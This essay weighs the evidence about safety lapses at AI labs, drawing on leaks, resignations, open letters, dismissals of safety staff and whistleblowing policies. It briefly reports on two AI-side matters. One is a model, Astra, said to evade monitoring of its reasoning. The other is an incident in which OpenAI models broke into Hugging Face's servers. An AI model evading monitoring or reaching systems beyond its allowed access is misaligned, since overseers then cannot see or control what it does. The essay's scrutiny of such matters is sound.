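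OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. It later admitted that it had launched the update even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This admission is good evidence that OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers' concerns, but it only indirectly supports the Financial Times report, whose sources complained about having too little time.

### The missing computing power

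In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised its new superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which researchers need a lot of to run experiments on large models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to this, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They told him that OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. The company did not respond to him.

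Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's co-leader, gave the story some support when he wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". But he gave no figures, and most research teams at AI labs would like more compute than they have. The claim that OpenAI broke a specific promise therefore rests mainly on the unnamed sources.

It also depends on what the promise meant. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained this to the team. OpenAI might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, totaling 20%. It might also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

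A New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That would be well below both 20% and 5%. Only the last reading would allow OpenAI to catch up later, and the company closed the team after ten months. The New Yorker's figure may not be independent of Fortune's account, because the team had only about 25 people when it closed and the two publications could easily have spoken to some of the same ones.

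That summer Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. If that was always the promise, work outside the superalignment team would count towards it, and OpenAI might have kept it. But OpenAI had made the original promise when it announced the team, as one reason to take the team seriously. Altman's version was also much harder to check, because "safety efforts" could cover anything from research on superintelligence to filtering offensive replies.

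Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage became serious. Five told him that it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever, the team's other leader, took part. If so, the team may have lost out because Sutskever lost influence. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean that OpenAI's leaders were withholding the promised resources even while Sutskever was still on the board.

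Two days after Kahn's article, another Fortune article, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024), left out both this disagreement and the anonymous sourcing. It described Kahn's article simply as news that OpenAI had failed to provide the promised compute. The claim is probably true, but no new evidence had appeared in those two days.

Court testimony has since added little about the compute. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit about how OpenAI closed its safety teams. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would disband the superalignment team, but news reports from the time dated the team's end to May of that year. Campbell may have misremembered or the newspaper may have condensed her answer, so even a date attributed to a named court witness can be wrong.

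### The 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a New York Times story, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two unnamed people told the Times that executives had informed staff at a company meeting in April 2023. The executives chose not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement.

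There were only two sources, but they described a meeting that many employees attended. If the meeting had not happened, OpenAI could have said so and expected its staff to back it up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher there, had also alluded to the breach on a podcast before the story appeared. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, but the comments the paper printed did not deny the breach. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* noted that the company had not confirmed it.

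It is less clear how much the hacker learned. The Times described the stolen material as details about the design of OpenAI's technologies, although the hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. ITPro reported that no algorithms, training data or results were believed to have leaked. These accounts could both be true if employees discussed designs in general terms, but outsiders cannot tell how useful the discussions would have been to a competitor or a foreign government.

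Well-defended organisations get hacked too, so the break-in alone does not prove carelessness. The decision not to involve the police is more troubling. The executives reportedly thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the theft a national security threat. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check.

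### Concerns about overseeing Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its Astra model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the model's improved performance would also make its reasoning harder for people to monitor. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026) reported that researchers inside and outside OpenAI were worried.

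OpenAI responded the same day in a blog post, saying that it had limited its use of the technique so that people could still follow Astra's reasoning, and that it would add further monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They disputed how dangerous the technique was, but by saying that OpenAI had limited its use, they confirmed that the company was using it.

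Some outside criticism was conditional. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki replied. Adler said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about other labs copying the technique and taking it further. That concern is serious, but it is mostly a prediction about what competitors will do, so it is hard to count as a lapse by OpenAI.

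On 3 September OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It contains more than 25 pages on how well monitoring works on the model, including an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI can hardly have produced all this in two days, so it had probably been planning to publish much of it even before the leak. Because of the leak, the public first heard about the issue from critics. The next day Mills (2026) told Axios readers in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra was excellent at avoiding monitoring.

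About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who denied leaking these concerns to The Information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The source remains publicly unknown, but this matters less because OpenAI did not deny using the technique.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

No comparable insider leak about a safety lapse at Google DeepMind or Anthropic seems to have reached the press by December 2026. Anthropic's internal documents do sometimes leak. In July 2025, Wired reported on a memo in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. The memo raised an ethical question about the company's funding but didn't concern a skipped test or a security failure.

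Staff at these two labs may have seen fewer lapses or may be more discreet. Reporters may also have spent more time cultivating sources at OpenAI. Outsiders can also see some problems without a leak, such as the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The motives of leakers

Leakers choose what to reveal, and they often have reasons to make a company look bad. OpenAI gave its staff plenty of such reasons in 2024. Goldman described a clash between early employees from AI research and safety and newer ones from sales, marketing and product development. The sources for the superalignment story sympathised with a team that had just lost that conflict, so they were unlikely to volunteer the times when OpenAI gave the team what it wanted.

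The GPT-4o story shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Its most memorable detail, the launch party, made OpenAI look as though it had decided the result in advance. But companies often plan celebrations before they finish a product, and the fallback plan could have kept a dangerous model off the market if the tests had gone badly. A reader who knew only about the party would have judged OpenAI too harshly. The correction came from a company representative who was also anonymous and had reasons to defend a process he had helped to run.

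A person who wants to damage a company can selectively leak true, embarrassing facts, if any exist, which is less risky than inventing a story that colleagues can contradict. In the OpenAI cases, later evidence and the company's replies mostly changed how serious the problem looked, without overturning the basic facts. OpenAI conceded the week of testing, the use of checkpoints and the technique in Astra. The details of the intrusion and the exact allocation of compute remain unconfirmed. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the main allegations was fabricated, although fabrication would be hard to detect where OpenAI said little.

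Leaking is also risky, which probably deters people with only trivial complaints. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Their fear was reasonable, because OpenAI had fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The reporters' story relied on one unnamed person, and Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers, later denied that the document he had shared was sensitive. Fear can also distort the evidence, because people may leave out details that would identify them, and others often need those details to check the claim.

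The sources' motives give little reason to doubt that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week, because the company agrees that it did. They are a much stronger reason not to treat a handful of leaks as a fair picture of how OpenAI usually behaves, since people who risk their jobs to talk to a reporter usually do so to report a problem.

Labs can correct a selective leak more easily than outsiders because they have the rest of the records. OpenAI could answer much of the superalignment story by publishing the team's quarterly compute allocations and explaining how it calculated the 20%. These figures would reveal something about OpenAI's total computing power, which it may have good commercial reasons to hide, but it could show them to an outside auditor in confidence.

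## Resignations, open letters and dismissals

Readers of an anonymous leak cannot tell how much the source saw. People who resign publicly, sign open letters or contest their dismissals usually give their names, so readers can look up what they worked on and for how long, and sometimes what they lost by speaking. But few have described a specific lapse. Most have given their opinion of the dangers of AI or objected to something their company was doing openly.

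### Resignations

Within days of leaving OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Goldman (2024) quoted the remark in *Exodus at OpenAI*, an article about the colleagues who had left after Leike. The remark was a judgement about the company's priorities. Leike also said that his team had struggled for computing power, which came closer to disclosing a lapse, but he gave no figures.

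Altman replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then wrote a longer answer, reposted on a forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They said that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI would keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". They did not mention computing power, the part of Leike's complaint that they could have settled with a number.

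Two more researchers resigned within a week of each other in February 2026. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in the New York Times. According to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that an advertising business built on this "archive of human candor" could give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them. She was objecting to a policy, and an outsider who had read about the advertising plans could have made much the same argument. She also raised the possibility of a lapse, writing that OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep users engaged.

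Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic that week, gave a judgement about risk, warning that the world was in peril. He also suggested that it had become difficult to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. Employees of almost any organisation could say that, and it doesn't identify a particular decision for outsiders to examine.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, gave a much more detailed account of leaving Google DeepMind. He resigned in mid-2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. According to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the contract lets the government use Gemini models for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal (Kanchwala, *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, 2026).

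Turner's campaign began with Google's sales to the US Department of Homeland Security. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he recalls that after the department's officers killed at least two people in January, he decided Google should stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. When the Pentagon contract came up, he proposed a framework for limiting military use and lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that nobody evaluated the framework, and that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon before it quietly did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed".

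Turner objected to a policy and accused Google of breaking its word. Outsiders could check part of the accusation, because Google's published principles had ruled out weapons until the company removed that passage in February 2025. He also described how executives respond when staff object, which outsiders rarely see. Whether he exposed a safety lapse depends on whether a limit on military use counts as a precaution. Another DeepMind employee, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned over military contracts that autumn. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Neither resignation is evidence about how well DeepMind tests its models.

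### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. His posts on X had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

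He was giving a judgement about risk and was unusually clear about its limits. In an interview with Axios the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also pointed out that he had not called the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

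Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune's headline for Huamani's report referred to what Coxon had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had spent most of those years at OpenAI. He was therefore better placed to describe OpenAI's habits than Anthropic's, though the press mostly introduced him as a former Anthropic researcher.

Skeptics suspect AI companies of advertising the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. Coxon said the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He left Anthropic before the six months required for any equity to vest, so he could not profit from a higher valuation of the company, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he was sincere, although he could still be wrong about the risk.

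Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, backed him publicly while keeping their jobs. Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but defended it, saying he believed it was "trying its best". Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said the closest thing developers have to a plan is the hope of making AIs good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

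These posts are stronger evidence than Coxon's about the state of alignment research at Anthropic, because both men work on it and he did not. They are also hard to explain as marketing. A company preparing to go public might like investors to think its product is powerful, but it is unlikely to want its head of alignment science to tell them that the product can't yet be made safe. The plan Marks described was not a secret. Nolan reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had expressed a similar idea in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned.

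On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at a hearing on the risks of AI. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) also lists Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo as witnesses. Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He also said that the companies run on a startup mindset: "Move fast, break things, fix them later."

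That second remark was about how the companies behave, which his resignation posts had covered only in general terms. But he was still describing a culture, and named no test or decision that the council could ask the companies about. The remark is also hard to reconcile with what he had told Axios about Anthropic, unless he was mainly thinking of OpenAI or did not think moving fast compromised safety.

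When New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked the companies how likely the worst outcome was, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI testified that she didn't know. Dwyer added that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, and that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But outsiders can now check OpenAI against this standard by asking to see that case each time it trains a new model.

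### Open letters

The June 2024 letter from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its thirteen signatories, eleven of them from OpenAI, argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. The group asked AI companies to make four commitments:

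- Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested financial benefits.
- To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
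- Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand two weeks earlier, when it started releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. The last demand is the most far-reaching, because a company that accepted it would have to tolerate the release of confidential information, and the employee would presumably judge whether the other processes had failed.

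The signatories' confidentiality agreements partly excuse the lack of detail that Platformer criticised. The signatories were asking for permission to disclose things, so it would be odd to dismiss their request because they had not yet disclosed them.

But Platformer also complained that people who sign such letters say little about what safe development would involve in practice, and rarely connect their fears to their company's products and policies. Confidentiality agreements do not explain this, because anyone can describe the tests a careful developer would run, or criticise a published policy, without revealing a secret. Platformer preferred a 165-page paper that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the same day, which at least set out an argument in full.

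Critics had similar complaints about Coxon two years later. Forlini objected that he had not told the public what to do about the danger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. The reason for Coxon's lack of detail seems to differ from that of the 2024 signatories, at least where Anthropic is concerned. He volunteered that he had not seen the company compromise safety under competitive pressure, so he may have had no lapse there to describe.

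Turner's case also suggests that contracts are only part of the explanation. He published names, conversations and a sequence of events, even though he was writing about one of Google's most sensitive contracts. An argument with executives about policy may be easier to describe than a failed security test, because readers can understand it without being told technical secrets. If so, insiders will tend to be most specific about ethics and company politics, and vaguest about the technical lapses that matter most for judging how careful a lab is.

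The other important letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signatories called for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Marks, who signed, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely.

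*Pacing the Frontier* has a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 letter and shows that worry about the pace of development extends well beyond a few dissidents. It is less useful as evidence about how any particular lab behaves. The companies together employ many thousands of people, and those who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter.

A large number of signatures can also reflect shared interests. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to reinstate Altman. Many of them had equity that would be worth millions if the company continued to succeed commercially. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had less to gain, because a slowdown would probably delay some of their companies' profits. However, they were asking for tools that could slow the whole industry, so they could sign without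 asking their own lab to fall behind its rivals.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, removed anything he thought was sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

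Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing a memo about its weak security with members of the board. By his account, OpenAI made clear when it fired him that the memo was a major reason. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, qualified the story with "at least according to Leopold", and that caution still seems right.

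Both sides agree that he raised concerns and shared something outside the company. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and whether the memo made OpenAI less forgiving. Outsiders could judge the document's sensitivity by reading it. The memo's effect is harder to judge, because they would need to know how OpenAI would have treated an employee who shared the same document but never complained to the board.

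### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October and reported that the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of that summer's break-out, in which OpenAI models got into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

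OpenAI first said that the people it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not name a specific violation or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

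The three former employees each gave a different account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department never did.
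- Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor.

On 8 October they published a joint four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing auditors'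 access. They also warned that its handling of the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information was involved, who received it, or whether they did something together or broke separate rules. The reasons Korbak and Wang reported have little in common. If Wang is right about what OpenAI told her, passing secrets to METR cannot fully explain all three dismissals. OpenAI may have discovered one matter while investigating the other, or it may have decided to remove the three and then looked for grounds.

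Some of this would be easy to check. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record, and Korbak's messages to METR would show what he passed on. Employers have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Privacy is a weaker reason here because all three have already discussed their dismissals publicly, and OpenAI could show the evidence to an independent reviewer without publishing it.

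Even the full record might not settle the dispute, because OpenAI could have found a real violation and still punished it more harshly than usual. Suppose twenty employees had kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, and OpenAI fired only the one who worked on safety. Its stated reason would be true, but it would not explain why OpenAI fired only her. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

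For now, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI neglected a particular precaution. None of the three former employees alleged publicly that the company had skipped a test or hidden a result, although Balesni accused it of putting its commercial interests first. The dismissals are better evidence that OpenAI's safety staff now have reason to be careful about what they share, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff who do not know which rule their colleagues broke cannot easily tell what is still allowed, and those who work with outside evaluators may share less than their job requires.

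### What a departure proves

People often leave AI labs for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini models, left Google for OpenAI, and David Silver left DeepMind to found a start-up, as The Decoder reported. Rivals would want to hire such people whether or not DeepMind was careless about safety.

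An outsider can't learn anything from the number of departures without a base rate, meaning how many people would have left anyway. Estimating that requires the number of staff, the normal rate of turnover and some idea of why people leave. In the best-known count, from August 2024, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and several alignment researchers.

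OpenAI lost 14 of 30 people in about eight months, which could be alarming or fairly ordinary depending on its normal turnover rate. Kokotajlo's estimate does not include that rate. If a fifth of researchers leave in a normal year, OpenAI would expect to lose six of the 30 in twelve months. The chance of losing at least 14, even in a full year, would be about one in a thousand if each person decided independently. But if normal turnover is 40%, which is conceivable at a young company whose rivals compete hard for its researchers, the chance rises to more than one in four.

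Kokotajlo's colleagues did not decide to leave independently of one another. He described people "individually giving up", but the team's two leaders left in May and OpenAI then closed the team. Researchers often follow a manager they admire, and some would probably have looked for another job once their team was gone, whatever they thought of the company's safety record. Closing the team is a sign of changing priorities, though, so it would be wrong to discount every departure it caused.

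The count is also one critic's estimate. It tracks existing staff and does not show how many replacements OpenAI hired. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. A fair test would compare the departure rates of safety staff and other OpenAI researchers over the same months. If half of the safety staff left but only a tenth of the others did, something was probably driving out people who worked on safety. If both groups left at the same rate, the cause was more likely something that affected everyone, such as better offers elsewhere.

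Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence and was not ready for it. But when Schulman left for Anthropic that August, he wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. Departing co-founders have reasons to be polite, but his statement is one of the few public explanations from that group, and it contradicts the usual account of why people left.

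An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. OpenAI had given the New York Times almost exactly the same statement in June, in response to a different complaint, *A Right to Warn*, so the statement is unlikely to contain information about either.

News coverage can make departures look more sudden than they were. In a post on 15 May 2024 that Fortune (2024) reproduced, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that four prominent safety-focused people had left OpenAI "over the last week or so". One of the four, Kokotajlo, had quit in April. People often learn of several resignations at once because reporters look for others after a famous one.

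Some staffing changes don't show up as departures. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning, and his successor left the team within a year. The company announced neither change publicly. A lab could move most of its safety researchers to other work without anyone resigning, so counting resignations would miss a large shift in its priorities.

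People who leave without comment are a bigger gap in the evidence. With about 770 employees and an annual turnover of a fifth, OpenAI would lose about 150 people a year. If ten of them publicly criticised its safety record, outsiders would know very little about the views of the other 140. Some might privately agree with the critics, while others might think the company was too cautious. Labs could ask leavers for their views on safety and let an independent organisation publish the totals, which would protect individuals and be more informative than another public resignation.

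Whether someone resigns also depends on what they think they can achieve by staying. Coxon and Hubinger appear to agree that AI could plausibly kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Coxon decided he should not help build it, while Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Someone who looked only at resignations would count Coxon as worried but miss Hubinger and Marks, two senior colleagues who said much the same thing and stayed.

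## Internal reporting channels and whistleblower law

Many insiders who go to the press or a regulator have already told their employer. According to *AI Companies*, an appeal from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI labs, three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised the matter inside their company. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers said that almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before they approached the media. The public seldom hears about concerns that a company resolved when they were first raised.

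### What happens to a concern inside a lab

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed internal reporting policy that any lab has published. It encourages a researcher who thinks her colleagues have skipped a safety test, for example, to bring it up in ordinary meetings first. If that doesn't work, she can go to the Compliance team in person or through a hotline that lets the team reply without learning her name. Compliance then consults subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

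OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Its aim is to check that the right decision makers have enough information. Compliance could therefore close the matter after finding that executives knew about the missing test and chose to launch anyway. This is partly reasonable, because people often disagree honestly about risk and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But the process is better suited to informing decision makers who don't know about a risk than to stopping those who recklessly accept it.

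OpenAI investigates allegations of misconduct by interviewing people and reviewing documents. It aims to acknowledge these allegations within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no time limits for safety concerns. The boundary between the two categories is unclear, because intentional violations of AI safety policy count as misconduct, while failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, is listed as a safety concern. The researcher's report could fall into either category, depending on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which she may not know.

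Anthropic has published a narrower policy, covering only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about him go to Anthropic's president. The officer presumably understands the issues well, but staff would be reporting breaches to the executive who oversees the framework.

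Neither process normally ends with a public statement. OpenAI shares the details of a report only with people who need to know them, and it lists leaks to the media among the misconduct that staff should report. Whether the company fixes the problem or wrongly dismisses the concern, outsiders learn nothing unless the employee takes it elsewhere. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is true of concerns that stay inside a lab, but it is an exaggeration overall, given how much has leaked.

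Reporting internally can also be risky. AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. This figure and the three-quarters figure describe different groups. If they described the same group, people who started inside would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC, though some gap is unavoidable because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. US law also increases the risk. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns insiders that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally and not to the SEC.

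### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies' whistleblowing policies. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators of how responsibly they develop AI, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside reviewers grades the companies in six areas. The institute, rather than the panel, scored the whistleblowing policies, with support from AIWI, and gave the panel the results as evidence.

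It rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, such as whether contractors can use it and whether staff can appeal against the outcome. The features fall under five headings. Four companies scored well above the rest:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
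| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** |

xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The institute gave no points for a feature when it found no information about it, so the scores measure how much of a recommended policy each company has put in writing and let the institute see. They do not measure whether employees can safely speak up. DeepSeek's zero could mean that it has no policy or that it has a good one it keeps private. Z.ai answered the institute's survey but skipped the section on whistleblowing.

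Google's score of 5.6, by contrast, depends heavily on what Google told the institute, because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can't check what Google said. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous contact, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks for this feature would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's.

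The companies differ more on protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety organisations. Anthropic and Google each scored 10 on this, while OpenAI scored zero. Four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR.

All nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring how well their system works, for instance by tracking retaliation, the length of investigations and whether whistleblowers were satisfied. Anthropic's zero may be a little harsh, since the company has publicly committed to monitoring and reviewing compliance with its policy. But no major lab published such figures when AIWI began its campaign. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study, which AIWI also cites, published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

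### The campaign for published policies

AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. The campaign asks labs to publish their whistleblowing policies and, ideally, how many reports they receive, how they respond and what happens to the people who report. OpenAI was then the only major lab with a public policy, a three-page document it had released in October 2024 after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, and OpenAI expanded its own to 13 pages in January 2026.

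AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun revising the policy before it received them. The Compliance team now has the central role, which reduces the involvement of company lawyers, whose duty is to protect OpenAI. AIWI still found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for somebody who disagrees with the outcome. It was also unclear how independent Compliance is from executives.

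One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, which usually carries a threat of legal action. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. Koch's discretion may help him persuade the company, but it also prevents outsiders from holding the letter against the lab that sent it, and they may suspect other labs instead.

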